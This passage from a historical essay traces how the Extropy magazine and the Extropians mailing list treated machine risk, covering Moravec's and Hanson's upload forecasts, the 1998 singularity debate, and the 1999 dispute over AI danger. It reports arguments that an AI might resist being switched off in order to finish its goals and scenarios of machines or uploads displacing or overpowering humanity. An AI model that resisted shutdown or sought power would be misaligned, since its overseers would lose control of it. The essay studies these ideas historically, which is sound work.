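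He also had to collect the money from shop sales from the distributors, whom he called "a major pain". He did this, the production and the marketing himself, on a salary from the Extropy Institute that he described as pitiful. He had produced four small magazines before, but he disliked the business side and was not good at it. He could not pay writers. In a 2023 comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, he recalled that two graduate students with no money had started the institute, which he said was not the best way to start an organization.

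More's account explains why *Extropy* stayed small and slow. It also suggests that the contents depended partly on what writers wanted to write about, since an editor who cannot pay them has little power to commission anything else.

Estimates of the readership vary widely. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported that the institute had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on its mailing list. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it left print. Both figures could be right if most readers subscribed without joining the institute, or if Goertzel was counting copies sold in shops.

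In March 1997, More announced in *Extropy Institute information* (1997) that *Extropy* would move to the web with no. 18, due in July. Membership of the institute cost $30 a year in the United States, or $25 for full-time students, and included a newsletter and discounts. Printed back issues cost $7 each, or $5 for no. 17, so a newcomer could buy the whole run for about $105 after the discount for large orders. The institute did not benefit from the change. More wrote in 2001 that its paid membership had peaked while the magazine was coming out and had never returned to that level, although far more people had heard of its ideas.

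The old issues did not go online at the same time. In September 1997 a reader asked for an electronic copy of "Deep Anarchy", an article from no. 5, and More offered to post him the printed issue for $5. A year later another reader asked for Bell's essay "Extropia" from no. 8, and Bell could send only the abstract. In 2017 Deku-shrub pieced together most of the run from scattered copies. A commenter then offered scans of seven issues, which would have left only no. 2 missing. The following year another commenter was still trying to reach him about the scans.

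### What the issues contained

The online index Reboil's *Extropy* lists 175 items in nos. 2 to 17, counting editorials, letters and reviews. Judging by their titles, about 15 deal with AI. Seven of these make up Simon Levy's course on neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells) and related methods, which began in no. 4 and ended in no. 13, in 1994. Most of the rest are book reviews or short pieces about software in no. 16. Another six items deal with uploading: four articles and reviews of two novels, *The Silicon Man* and *Permutation City*. Together, AI and uploading account for about 12 per cent of the list.

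No title in the index mentions a danger from AI or uploads, though a general piece, such as the forecasts in no. 15 by Drexler, More and five others, could easily contain a warning. Only three items clearly dealt with machines that might displace people or use force against them, fewer than the four articles about love and sex in no. 3 alone. The three were an article by Hans Moravec in no. 10, a forum on automated police and defence in no. 12, and Robin Hanson's article on uploads in no. 13.

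Extropy published debates between its contributors. In 1990, no. 5 ran "Arch-Anarchy", an essay signed "A", alongside More's "Deep Anarchy", and no. 6 followed the same year with a forum on arch-anarchy in which More, Bell and A all took part. No. 13 printed "Two Questions for Extropians" by the novelist Charles Platt, together with More's response. Contributors could have debated machine risk in the same way.

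### Moravec's successors

Moravec's ideas appeared in *Extropy* almost from the start, when More reviewed his book *Mind Children* (October 1988) in no. 2. *After Life*, an article Moravec adapted from the book, describes learning as a faster form of evolution than Darwinian evolution, since an animal that learns does not have to grow a new body for each experiment. Intelligent machines could be faster still, and Moravec wanted people to build them despite the danger.

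Moravec wrote *Pigs in Cyberspace* for a talk in May 1992, and *Extropy* printed it as a three-page article in no. 10, in March 1993. The text also circulated on Usenet, so some readers may have seen it before the magazine arrived. Moravec (1992) argued that people are badly suited to exploring space and that robots would take over the work as they became smarter. As the robots spread, less and less of their territory would be undeveloped frontier, so they would have to compete by using the matter and space they already had in ever more refined ways.

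A person might try to join the AIs by uploading. Moravec thought an uploaded human would do badly, like somebody in a heavy diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". The upload would still be simulating a body it no longer needed, while the AIs around it rearranged themselves to suit each task. It might then buy better mental programs from the AIs and replace its own, one at a time, until it was much like them. People disappear in this story without any machine having to attack them, because each replacement makes sense to the person who buys it.

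This is a claim about machines displacing humanity, but Moravec did not present it as a warning. Goertzel quotes an exchange from the same year in which the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec what his robots would do to society. Moravec answered that it hardly mattered, because humans would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought Moravec was partly playing devil's advocate. That July, according to the *Extropians Digest* (1993), Moravec wrote on the Extropians mailing list that in the easiest future the robots would take over as soon as they could and "biology is a dead duck". He had sketched another future in which people held on to the Earth by managing the robots cleverly, but he expected even that to be temporary.

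Someone who accepted Moravec's forecast but cared more than he did about keeping humans around could have drawn the opposite conclusion. *Pattern Identity*, an essay in an online anarchist library, came close to doing so. It cites *Extropy* by page and mainly disputes that copying a mind would preserve the person, but it also asks what would happen to people who did upload. AIs that did not have to carry a human mind would be more efficient and could soon surpass the uploads at everything. Drexler had expected such machines to do a million years of research in one year. The essay concludes that they could outclass us very quickly "with a code of values we can only speculate on". Even if most were friendly, competition among them might lead them to restrict people more and more, to keep people from slowing them down.

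That was a serious argument about machine risk, and it drew largely on material from *Extropy*. But it appeared elsewhere, and the index lists no reply to it in the magazine.

### The forum on automated police

The forum in no. 12 was about "nanarchy", a system of automated police and defence that would do some of a government's work. Hanson, Drexler, Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and a contributor called Dinkelacker took part. The idea appealed to libertarians because machines that only prevented violence would not need a state to direct them.

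Nanarchy would also raise the problem of control directly. Anyone who could switch the machines off or change their orders would hold the power that the system was supposed to take from governments. If nobody could, everyone would depend on the original instructions being right, as the people in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" did. Drexler had raised the problem of control in *Engines of Creation*, so he was well placed to see the difficulty. Judging by the titles, no later issue has an article or forum on the subject, so any argument that began in no. 12 probably ended there or moved to the mailing list.

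### Hanson's upload economy

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) made the most careful argument in *Extropy* about machines displacing people. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and thought that designing an intelligent program from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever faced. Computers might therefore match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think.

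Uploading would offer a way round this. Researchers would need to understand how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, work and respond to their neighbours. They could then take a real brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works. The model would behave like the original person, whether or not it felt anything.

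Until then human labour would still be valuable, because nothing else could do most of the work. An upload able to write novels or do mathematics would therefore earn money for whoever had paid to create it, and investors would create more. An upload could also be copied, and each copy would start work at once with all the original's training. Hanson thought the ability to copy uploads would matter more than their immortality or speed.

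He used the example of a contract lawyer. Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. A few of them have uploaded, and one decides that a copy of her would find life worth living on $20,000, which covers its computer, its power and repayments on the loan that paid for the copy. She agrees to be copied as long as lawyers earn more than $20,000. The copies compete for the same work, so the wage falls to nearly $20,000. Other lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but they must still accept the lower wage or leave the profession. A large share of contract lawyers will be copies of her.

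The argument holds even if only a few uploads think this way, provided they cannot agree to restrict their numbers. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies. A profession that depends on creativity might also suffer if all its members thought alike. But an upload could borrow money to learn a new trade, so he expected most trades to follow eventually.

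### Selection among minds

Falling wages would also change what sort of minds existed. For the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population in many countries. Hanson thought this depended partly on how slowly people reproduce. If children inherit their parents' values, the values that lead to the most descendants should become the most common over enough generations, but the modern world changes too fast for this to have much effect.

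Copying would remove the delay. The upload population could grow as fast as factories built computers, and a copy would share its original's values far more exactly than a child shares its parents'. People who refused to be copied would become a smaller part of the population. People who copied themselves for company would multiply at first and then run out of money. The winners would be those whose choices brought their whole line of copies the highest long-run return. Hanson expected them to work hard for low wages, give up most luxuries, and "value life even when life is hard or short". Investors would speed this up by looking for such people and lending to them first.

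Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. An upload could send a copy to try a venture that would probably fail but would pay very well if it succeeded. If the venture failed, the copy would lose its computer and stop running. Most people now would call that dying, but Hanson expected selection to favour minds that thought of it more like forgetting a party after getting drunk, because only the time since the copy was made would be lost.

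His economic argument does not depend on uploads having tiny bodies, but he playfully worked out what such bodies might be like. He calculated that an upload about 7 millimetres tall could have a brain and body running 260 times faster than ours. It would use 16 watts and glow in the air like Tinkerbell. Billions could live in one high-rise building, under an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day.

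### His case for accepting uploads

Hanson argued that people should welcome this future, or at least not try to stop it. Total wealth would rise because there would be far more workers. People who owned shares in firms that lent to uploads could lose their wages and still get richer. He therefore advised readers to spread their savings widely, and perhaps to sell part of their future wages for other assets. If voters demanded action, he thought governments should tax uploads and pay those who lost out rather than impose a ban. He acknowledged that governments had often failed to make such bargains and might fail again.

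He also thought delay would make things worse. Computers would keep improving while a ban lasted, so the first uploads after it would be cheap to copy and very fast. A few dozen people could then fill almost every job with billions of copies before anyone else had a chance. The change would also be more sudden, which would raise the risk of war. He concluded that people working on technology should consider speeding up the development of uploading.

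The uploads might still refuse to repay their loans and seize everything. Hanson answered that short people could also revolt tonight and kill all the tall people, but they do not, partly because they have tall friends and partly because a society that allowed one such massacre might kill blond people next. Because revolts and wars are more common between groups that live apart, he wanted uploads to live, work and trade with everyone else under the same laws, and thought it dangerous to treat them as property.

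Other parts of Hanson's article weaken the comparison. Short people are about as able as tall people and have no special way of organizing, whereas uploads could think hundreds of times faster than humans, and he expected some families of copies to be very loyal to one another. If a few dozen such families filled most jobs, they could agree on a revolt much more easily than millions of short strangers could. They would also have less reason to fear being the next victims, since they could tell copies of themselves from everyone else. Integration might still help, but it would have to offset these advantages.

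Hanson extended his answer to AI in a one-sentence footnote, writing that a similar argument applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. This is a big step, because an upload begins as a copy of a human being, with friends and a conscience, and an AI designed from scratch might have neither. In 1996 Hanson told the mailing list that the law could deter a malicious AI because, in the worst case, people would hunt it down and kill it, but this threat would deter only an AI that expected to lose.

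### Twelve years to a published debate

Hanson thanked 12 people, including Moravec, Vinge, Finney and More, for comments on his drafts, and another ten for earlier discussions, many of them on the Extropians mailing list. The article had therefore been through a good deal of criticism before it was printed, but people who bought no. 13 in a bookshop saw only the finished version.

One criticism concerned people who had nothing to invest. In July 1993, eight months before the date on the article, Hanson told the list that people who spread their assets widely need not suffer from great inequality. Moravec replied that most people have relatives who would not survive if they had to be successful investors, and that even clever people have bad luck. He asked what would happen to someone whose investments fell to nothing when their labour was almost worthless. The article's tax proposal is a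 partial answer, though Hanson did not mention the question.

Nobody else seems to have replied in *Extropy*. Hanson wrote a second article, "Lilliputian Uploads", for no. 14, and the index shows no response to either article in the journal's last four issues. A reader named Joe Strout put the first article on the web in June 1995, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website republished it in June 2001.

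In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes called the future Hanson described a "dismal, elitist utopia" in which a few successful uploads ruled over an enormous population working for the price of electricity and disk space. Hanson did not learn of the criticism until March 2006. He replied the next day on the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list because he knew Hughes read it. Hanson and Hughes (2006) is a lightly edited transcript of the debate that followed.

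Hanson objected that he had written nothing about a ruling elite. He had predicted that some people would have many more copies than others, which is different from some uploads being much richer than others. He had also suggested taxing uploads, so he had not dismissed redistribution. Above all, he had been trying to forecast what would happen, and had said little about what ought to happen.

Hughes apologised for his tone and accepted that Hanson had not explicitly predicted a concentration of wealth. But he held to his main point that most people would not trust a promise that they would be better off once machines had made their work worthless, particularly if they thought unaccountable elites ran their governments. He called a rapid singularity "both dangerous and anti-democratic", and wanted a guaranteed basic income and strong regulation to slow the change if it came quickly.

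Hanson then clarified that with cheap uploads, most humans would be unable to earn a living no matter what anyone did. The only way to keep uploads' wages high would be to stop the vast majority of uploads from existing, with population controls far harsher than China's. He also asked which of eight groups Hughes wanted to help, since someone could be human or uploaded, rich or poor, and have few copies or many. The poorest in money would be the uploads whom a ban kept from existing.

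Hanson was right about the text of the article, which contains no ruling class. Hughes had the stronger political argument, because Hanson's promise that nearly everyone could gain depends on people owning assets or on governments compensating those who do not. Moravec had found the same weakness 13 years earlier. The exchange still improved the argument, because readers could now see that the two men disagreed less about the forecast than about what to do if it came true.

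Slow printing can explain only a small part of the 12 years, since the article was free on the web for most of that time. Hughes moved in transhumanist circles with different politics, and he published his objection in a book that Hanson had no particular reason to read. Once Hanson knew about it, the two could argue on a list they both used, but they argued mainly about wages and inequality, and hardly at all about whether people could lose control of the machines.

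### Optimism and the choice of subjects

More and Bell published "The Extropian Declaration" in no. 5. More followed it in no. 6 with "The Extropian Principles", which his own later chapter, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), describes as the first fully developed transhumanist philosophy. He revised the principles in nos. 9 and 11, and again in January 1996. The 1996 version, *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy and other good things, including growth. Extropianism is the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Optimism was part of the creed. More devoted an essay in no. 8 to "Dynamic Optimism", and by 2000 the institute was asking followers on its website to pursue progress with "practical optimism".

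When More posted the 1996 version of the principles to the mailing list, he said they set out attitudes that extropians shared to various degrees, and so explained the range of topics on the list. They probably also explain the range of topics in the magazine, which drew on many of the same people. The magazine called itself a vaccine against future shock and did not pay its writers, so people who feared intelligent machines had little reason to contribute.

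More told McClellan that he published only what seemed to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility". This test did not depend on optimism, so a warning about machines could pass it as easily as a promise could. He said that extropian ideas needed no new physics, and that extropians just followed a chain of reasoning further than most people were prepared to. He also insisted that they were trying out ideas and knew there might be problems. According to the Internet Archive's description of its scan of *Extropy* (1993), the magazine also considered the possible unwanted side effects of new technologies.

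The magazine's contents partly support More. He printed Moravec's bleak forecast and Platt's questions, and there is no evidence that he rejected an article about machine risk. But he also gave much space to people who thought warnings in general were mistaken. The economist Julian Simon, who argued that scares about population and natural resources were unfounded, wrote articles for nos. 11 and 16, and no. 9 had a feature on his books. More told McClellan that environmental activists often exaggerated visions of doom on purpose, although he thought people who planned to live for centuries had good reason to look after the planet. In his 1997 notice, More listed machine intelligence among the magazine's subjects, alongside smart drugs and how to abolish income tax, and promised to make readers "more informed, powerful, and prepared".

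Optimism therefore seems to have affected how contributors treated machine risk more than whether they could mention it. Moravec expected machines to replace people and was content with that, while Hanson expected them to take people's jobs and recommended investing in mutual funds. Goertzel noticed a conflict between More's hope that improved humans would be benevolent and Moravec's indifference to whether any humans survived, which he called both the movement's core weakness and a source of its energy. No article in the index appears to set these two views against each other, though one that did would have raised the question of machine risk directly.

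More had argued in *Cryonics* that optimism was more likely than gloom to bring about a good result. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to start a company or a magazine, because people who expect to fail often do not try. It works less well for a danger that someone has to notice before anyone can fix it. An optimist could have treated the control of intelligent machines as one more limit to overcome and written about how to do it, roughly as Drexler had done with assemblers in 1986. More later proposed a "Proactionary Principle" against what he still called, in 2023, the "disastrous precautionary principle".

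## The Extropians mailing list

The people around *Extropy* also argued by email, on a mailing list that began in 1991 and outlived the printed magazine. Science-fiction readers had been using mailing lists for twelve years by then. In September 1979 Richard Brodie, on leave from Harvard and newly employed at Xerox, created a list called SF-LOVERS on the ARPANET, which linked universities and companies doing research for the American government. By his own account, quoted in *Fw: sf-lovers* (Hauben, 2012), he logged in to a public computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, edited a text file and posted an announcement.

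By mid-January 1980 the messages were overloading one of MIT's computers, and the list nearly lost its hosting there. Trei (1985), in *The birth of SF-Lovers*, explains that a daily digest was started because of this problem, and that Roger Duffey moderated it for the first year or so. By 1981 it had many hundreds of readers. The digest was much like an apa mailing, since a volunteer sent everyone the same bundle, but it came out daily instead of quarterly and nobody had to print anything. Readers needed a network account, though, and most fans had no employer or university that could give them one.

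Keeping a record was harder because the MIT computer had only 400 megabytes of disk space for about a hundred users, according to Chiappa (2012), in *Fw: sf-lovers*. The oldest message in the archive, from September 15, 1979, announces a new paperback. Three days later, Brodie asked whether someone could spare the space to store back issues. He remembered the first message as a list of award winners, so some of the earliest messages are probably lost.

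### Who could join

According to More, Perry Metzger started the Extropians list. Metzger describes himself in CryptoCoinsNews' *Extropian Roots Bitcoin* as a market anarchist and a "Systems and Security Geek". He was one of the list's most prolific writers until he left it altogether. In its early years the list was only for paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else. This made it harder to access than *Extropy*, which anyone could buy in a bookshop.

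Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, saw two advantages in the list's privacy. Subscribers could say what they thought with some confidence that their employers would not hear about it, and some believed they could post copyrighted articles because sharing them on a private list did not count as publishing.

May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalls that for most of 1993 the list carried more messages a day than Cypherpunks, a large list about cryptography and privacy. Subscribers complained about the noise. The organizers tried rating messages and their writers, and attempted to limit how many messages each person could send, but May thought these measures did more harm than the noise. The organizers also had software that let readers block particular people or subjects, or block everything and then choose what to let in, according to *Future of the list* (1993).

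May and Metzger had both left by early 1994. In one week that spring, 21 people sent 24 messages, according to a count that Wilson (1994) forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics*. Only three people wrote more than once, so hardly anyone could have made a claim, received an objection and answered it that week. By January 1996 May had heard that the list averaged less than one message a day and that the extropians were putting more of their energy into the magazine. Email was as fast and cheap as in 1993, but the list had lost several of the people who kept it lively. May compared a list like this to an empty bar, and thought it much easier to filter a busy list than to revive a quiet list.

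A new, public list replaced the old one in the summer of 1996. Anyone with an internet account could join by emailing a one-line command, and More mentioned no charge in his March 1997 notice, whereas three issues of *Extropy* cost American readers $13 in June 1996. Open access brought complaints about newcomers, and in December 1997 one subscriber was appalled by the "elitist attitude" of those who wanted to keep them out. More (1998) offered a compromise in *Extropians list to become two lists*. The existing list would stay open to everyone, including people who opposed extropian ideas, while members of the Extropy Institute would get a second list where they could discuss ideas in depth without having to defend the basics. Membership then cost $95 a year, or $30 for students.

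### The archive

The surviving archive of the old list covers 1996 to 2003 and has about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors. The list's successor, now called ExI-Chat, has its own archive starting in October 2003, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*.

Almost nothing from the first five years is public, apart from scattered copies such as the 1993 digest containing Moravec's forecast. Muehlhauser explains that subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private, so publishing the messages now would require permission from everyone involved. He said this private period ended in 1998, but Wei Dai's copy also contains messages from 1996 and 1997. Freeman was already giving out the address of a public web archive in August 1996. Freeman concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost", and More suggested that its subscribers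 repost their best messages.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky learned that the early messages were missing and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, because he had kept nearly all of them himself. His copies preserved the record for historians, but newcomers still had no way to look up whether someone had already answered an argument in 1992.

The public archive begins in the year the last printed issue of *Extropy* came out, so readers cannot compare what the same people wrote on the list and in the journal while both were active.

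### How email changed a discussion

Replies on the list reached every subscriber at once and cost almost nothing to send. Subscribers didn't have to wait for the next issue, cut a letter to fit the page or persuade an editor to print it.

This encouraged people to publish rough work. During the 1998 debate on the singularity, a subscriber named Doug Bailey apologised for a badly organised message he had written in one go, explaining that he would never have sent it if he had waited to improve it. Vernor Vinge said he liked this, because he often found himself "near-frozen by the compulsion to optimize".

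Subscribers also quoted the message they were answering, usually a few lines at a time, and replied below each piece. A reader could follow the argument without the earlier messages at hand, whereas a FAPA member had to remember which fanzine a comment referred to. Misunderstandings were also easier to fix. In 1943 Norm Stanley had guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous sentence because asking would have taken three months. When one of Yudkowsky's opponents wrote that it was hard to "underestimate" people's tendency to be morons, Yudkowsky asked whether he had meant "overestimate".

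Quoting line by line made it harder to stay on one subject, because writers tended to answer each sentence separately. One message from Yudkowsky on August 1, 1999, runs to several thousand words, including quotations. He started with how to test uploading on animals and went on to whether copies of a person would mind being deleted, why aliens had not eaten the Earth, whether pleasure can be a goal, and whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. An editor would probably have made him choose among these subjects. Both threads below also wander to some extent.

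### The 1998 debate on the singularity

Hanson had organized the September 1998 debate to keep people on one subject, Vinge's version of the singularity. Hal Finney began with the popular comparison that superhuman minds would be as far above us as we are above insects, so we could not hope to understand them. He replied that a butterfly understands nothing, but its instincts still work as a model of the world. It avoids large animals, including people, some of whom do try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have done well by living alongside us. Finney argued that we might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

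This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks the future beyond the singularity is completely unknowable, and a warning about machines depends on at least some predictions about that future. But insects got their instincts through millions of years of natural selection, in which those that reacted badly to large animals died, and people would have no such experience of superhuman minds.

Finney and Hanson also argued about Vinge's expectation that progress would accelerate because computers would run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson pointed out that economic growth had risen greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that computers had become much faster over the past century without growth rising much. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to show an effect, but would dominate it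 within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years or so, growing about 41 per cent a year, and he was not sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

Vinge replied on September 16, nine days after Finney's first messages, and Hanson forwarded the reply to the list. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which superhuman intelligence changes the world suddenly, from a soft one, in which the change is gradual. He called betting on the outcome foolish, but said that if he had to, he would rank a very hard takeoff as most likely, arising from large networks of small computing devices. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage such complicated software. He gave no probabilities, so critics could not tell how much more likely he thought the first outcome was. Hanson complained that Vinge had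 dramatic opinions about timing and speed but would not defend them, and said the same of Drexler.

Vinge gave a clearer answer to another subscriber, Mike Lorrey, who had argued that the singularity is really a horizon that keeps moving ahead of us. In Lorrey's view, people who become more intelligent will see further and still think of themselves as human. Three days later Vinge agreed that "horizon" might suit people who changed in this way. But he thought the change would probably be as great as that from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a human, and that it might then make little sense to say the same person had survived.

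The debate's most precise argument came from Yudkowsky's essay "Staring Into the Singularity", which Hanson quoted on September 18. Yudkowsky assumed that computers double in speed every two years while people design them. Once computers as capable as their designers take over the work, the first doubling takes two years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, so computing power becomes infinite on a predictable date.

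Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace of computer improvement. He ruled out humanity as a whole, because the world's population had tripled since 1930 and computers had not improved correspondingly faster. The pace did not seem to depend in this way on the number of people designing computers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He did not expect the doubling time to halve if twice as many people designed computers next year.

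This is a good objection to the idea that progress simply follows the amount of thinking, but it is weaker when researchers are faster rather than more numerous. Someone who thinks twice as fast can do two years' work in one, unless she has to wait for a factory or an experiment. Two people working at normal speed often can't, because some steps have to follow others.

Damien Sullivan joined in less than two hours later. He wrote that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so machines had been helping to improve machines for years. The result had been steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

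Yudkowsky answered Hanson the same afternoon. He said he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. It assumed the doublings could continue forever and left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought. His real reason for expecting a singularity was that he thought he could bring it about himself. He believed that, given as much computing power as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

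In under three hours, Hanson had got Yudkowsky to drop his calculation. Yudkowsky's case now rested only on his confidence in his own ability, which nobody else on the list could check. Later that day he wrote a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which an economist, a nanotechnologist and a "cognitive engineer" each see the singularity in terms of their own field.

In the fifteen messages Hanson selected, the participants argue about whether superhuman intelligence will come, how fast, and how strange it will be. They hardly mention whether it might harm anyone.

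### AI or enhanced humans

In the summer of 1999 subscribers argued about that danger. On July 22 a man who signed himself den Otter criticised Yudkowsky for wanting to build a self-improving AI and then hoping it would be kind to people "instead of using our atoms for something more useful". He called this "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He preferred to develop uploading and then upload everyone in the project at the same moment, so that nobody would get a head start.

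Paul (1999), in *IA vs. AI*, agreed with him the next day and argued for intelligence amplification (IA), improving human minds instead of building new ones. Yudkowsky replied 54 minutes later that he had used almost the same words about attempts to slow the singularity down. Billy Brown thought uploading was much harder than its supporters realised, and suggested starting with brain implants and moving to software gradually. More joined on July 28, and the argument was still going on August 1.

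Part of the dispute was about dates. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a self-improving AI around 2020. He expected uploading in about 2040, based on an estimate by Ralph Merkle, whose paper on repairing frozen brains had appeared in *Cryonics*. Den Otter's plan to upload many people at once would need cheap, reliable equipment, which Yudkowsky did not expect until 2060. To save humanity, AI would have to arrive about five years earlier than he expected, and den Otter's uploads about 45 years earlier. In March Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, and he now told den Otter that the uploading plan would cut the chance of success to 1 per cent.

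Den Otter replied that people had owned nuclear weapons for more than fifty years without fighting a nuclear war. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor guide to nanotechnology, because nuclear weapons take years and great resources to build, other countries can detect the work in advance, and the weapons do not copy themselves. With nanotechnology, he argued, one person in a laboratory could go from nothing to a full arsenal in hours. Harris had feared much the same thing in *Cryonics* ten years earlier.

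If Yudkowsky was right about the war, even a dangerous AI might be worth the risk. But his whole case for haste depended on the order in which these technologies arrived, and he had little basis for the dates. In 2015 nobody had built an assembler. Den Otter also noticed that AI researchers could change the odds they quoted. If some of the best of them switched to enhancing people, enhancement would be more likely to succeed first. Donaldson had made a similar point with his story about betting on a man's laundry. Yudkowsky answered that no number of researchers could close a twenty-year gap.

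They also disagreed about what a superhuman machine would want. Den Otter thought it would have to be selfish, because nothing can achieve anything unless it survives. Yudkowsky countered that someone who wants to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die attacking people who were trying to prevent it. He accepted that survival would help with most goals, but only as a means, so a machine need not value it for its own sake. Den Otter agreed that survival was, strictly speaking, an auxiliary goal.

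Yudkowsky's logic was right, but it should not have reassured him much. A machine that wants to survive only so that it can finish a task has as much reason to stop people from switching it off as one that values survival for its own sake. In his timeline, Muehlhauser finds this idea in a 1977 novel, *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a computer program learns to protect itself and gather resources. The idea later became a standard argument for machine risk. Yudkowsky had accepted its main premise in 1999 but did not treat it as a reason to slow down.

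More had greater hope for cooperation. He thought that even very powerful beings would benefit from trade and so should welcome uploaded humans as partners. Den Otter replied that beyond a certain level of power, competitors are more trouble than they are worth, and he could not see why something able to redesign itself would need anyone else. More's argument works only while people have something that the machine cannot get more easily by taking or making it, and Moravec's diver among the dolphins would probably have had little to offer.

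Yudkowsky put the chance that the machine would be friendly at 50 per cent, though he said it felt like 10 on some days and 70 on others. He thought even 10 per cent would be humanity's best chance. He added that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. He wanted to serve whatever goals turned out to be right, and he trusted a superhuman intelligence to identify them better than he could.

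Neither man changed his plan. Den Otter had not expected to persuade Yudkowsky, but he hoped that "maybe someone else will follow my advice", and the public list had many other readers. By August 1, the two had replied to each other several times in ten days on the same question, and three other people had joined in. No comparable exchange had taken place in *Cryonics* in 1989 after Donaldson raised the subject of autonomous robots.

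### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Den Otter knew he was arguing against the prevailing view, and wrote that someone had to challenge "the supremacy of the AI meme" now and then. The extropians' answers to common questions seem to reflect that prevailing view. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes a 1998 calculation that a brain had about 50,000 times the raw power of the computers a company could buy for the cost of one engineer. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years, the gap would close in about 32 years. The most common guess for the start of the singularity was 2035. None of these answers includes a warning that the machines might be dangerous.

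Yudkowsky had been more confident before 1999. In his message of August 1, he told den Otter that he used to believe the singularity was an absolute good and that superhuman minds would be nice to people. By then he considered these beliefs "extremely tentative", but he still wanted the singularity to happen quickly. He answered "Yep" when den Otter asked whether a true "Singularitarian" was someone who wanted a singularity as soon as possible at almost any cost.

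Yudkowsky was also organizing people who agreed with him. In April 1999 he launched a list called Singularitarians and approved every subscriber himself. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, required applicants he did not know to send him a draft of their first message or some other reason to let them in. In September he asked how the Extropy and Foresight Institutes had found their first members and money (Yudkowsky, 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). He was therefore looking into starting an organization a month after saying that he would not slow anything down, and before he had made the control of AI his main concern.

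The Singularity Institute and the SL4 list followed in 2000. By the time of the long dispute on SL4 about whether such machines would be dangerous by default, Yudkowsky was arguing that they would be. In 1999 he had compared the question to a coin toss and had still been willing to go ahead.

He had stopped being sure that superhuman machines would be kind and decided that people would have to make them so. Later he changed his mind again. Mindplex reports that he used to promote "Friendly AI", the idea that people could design a machine to be benevolent, but now considers it a failed project because developers build systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. He concluded that people almost certainly could not make superhuman machines kind with current methods.

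The 1999 thread is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed at the time, but it does not show that den Otter persuaded him to change his mind. Den Otter stated the danger clearly, and Yudkowsky, who still wanted to hurry, had to answer him in public.

### Too many messages

The index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages, or about 53 a day. Many subscribers remembered the early list as better, but Tom Bell warned them in June 1999 against "ancestor worship". He recalled that the list had argumentative and badly informed subscribers in the early 1990s too. The institute had expelled at least one, who apparently came back under several false names to keep complaining.

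That same week, More was unhappy enough to suggest, in *New horizons for the Extropians list* (1999), closing the list while the institute worked out what it was for. He was uncomfortable with people seeing it as the institute's main list. He supported Hanson's proposal that subscribers should post well-developed essays, and considered reviving a separate list for them. In effect, he wanted to bring back some of the care that had gone into the magazine.

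People also kept repeating themselves. In October 1999 John Grigg told the list about Thomas Donaldson's review, in the latest issue of *Cryonics*, of a book by the roboticist Kevin Warwick. The book predicted that computers would take over the world, which Donaldson found "almost laughable". He argued that computers would not want power just because they were intelligent, and that the cleverest people seldom rule human societies. He also thought people could make computers more obedient than any slave and program them to ask for instructions whenever something came up outside their duties.

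Donaldson had complained in 1989 that grey goo "never consults us", and he was now proposing machines that would consult people. This improved on his earlier choice between robots with complete instructions and robots with none. But Grigg noted that subscribers had already discussed the idea many times, and he ended by apologising for raising the question of AI again. A newcomer could have searched the public archive, which was three years old by then, but people still repeated the argument because writing a new message was easier than finding and reading the old ones.

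The list brought the institute little income. Paid membership never regained the peak it reached while the magazine was being published, although More noted that by 2001 the institute also had many "Free Electronic Members".

### More and Yudkowsky in 2026

On January 9, 2026, More and Yudkowsky held an online debate about the future of AI with two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. The Mindplex account of the debate is by a transhumanist who describes himself as firmly pro-AI. Yudkowsky argued that building a superhuman intelligence with current methods would kill everyone. He said an AI would not have to hate people to kill them, because it might have another use for their atoms. Den Otter had made the same argument against him in 1999, in nearly the same words.

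Max More emphasised the danger of not building such machines. He said that everyone alive is dying of old age and that advanced AI could help to prevent it. Yudkowsky had also argued in 1999 that people would die if the work did not go ahead, but he expected a war to kill them. Ageing kills individuals without ending humanity, so it is a weaker reason to risk everyone at once.

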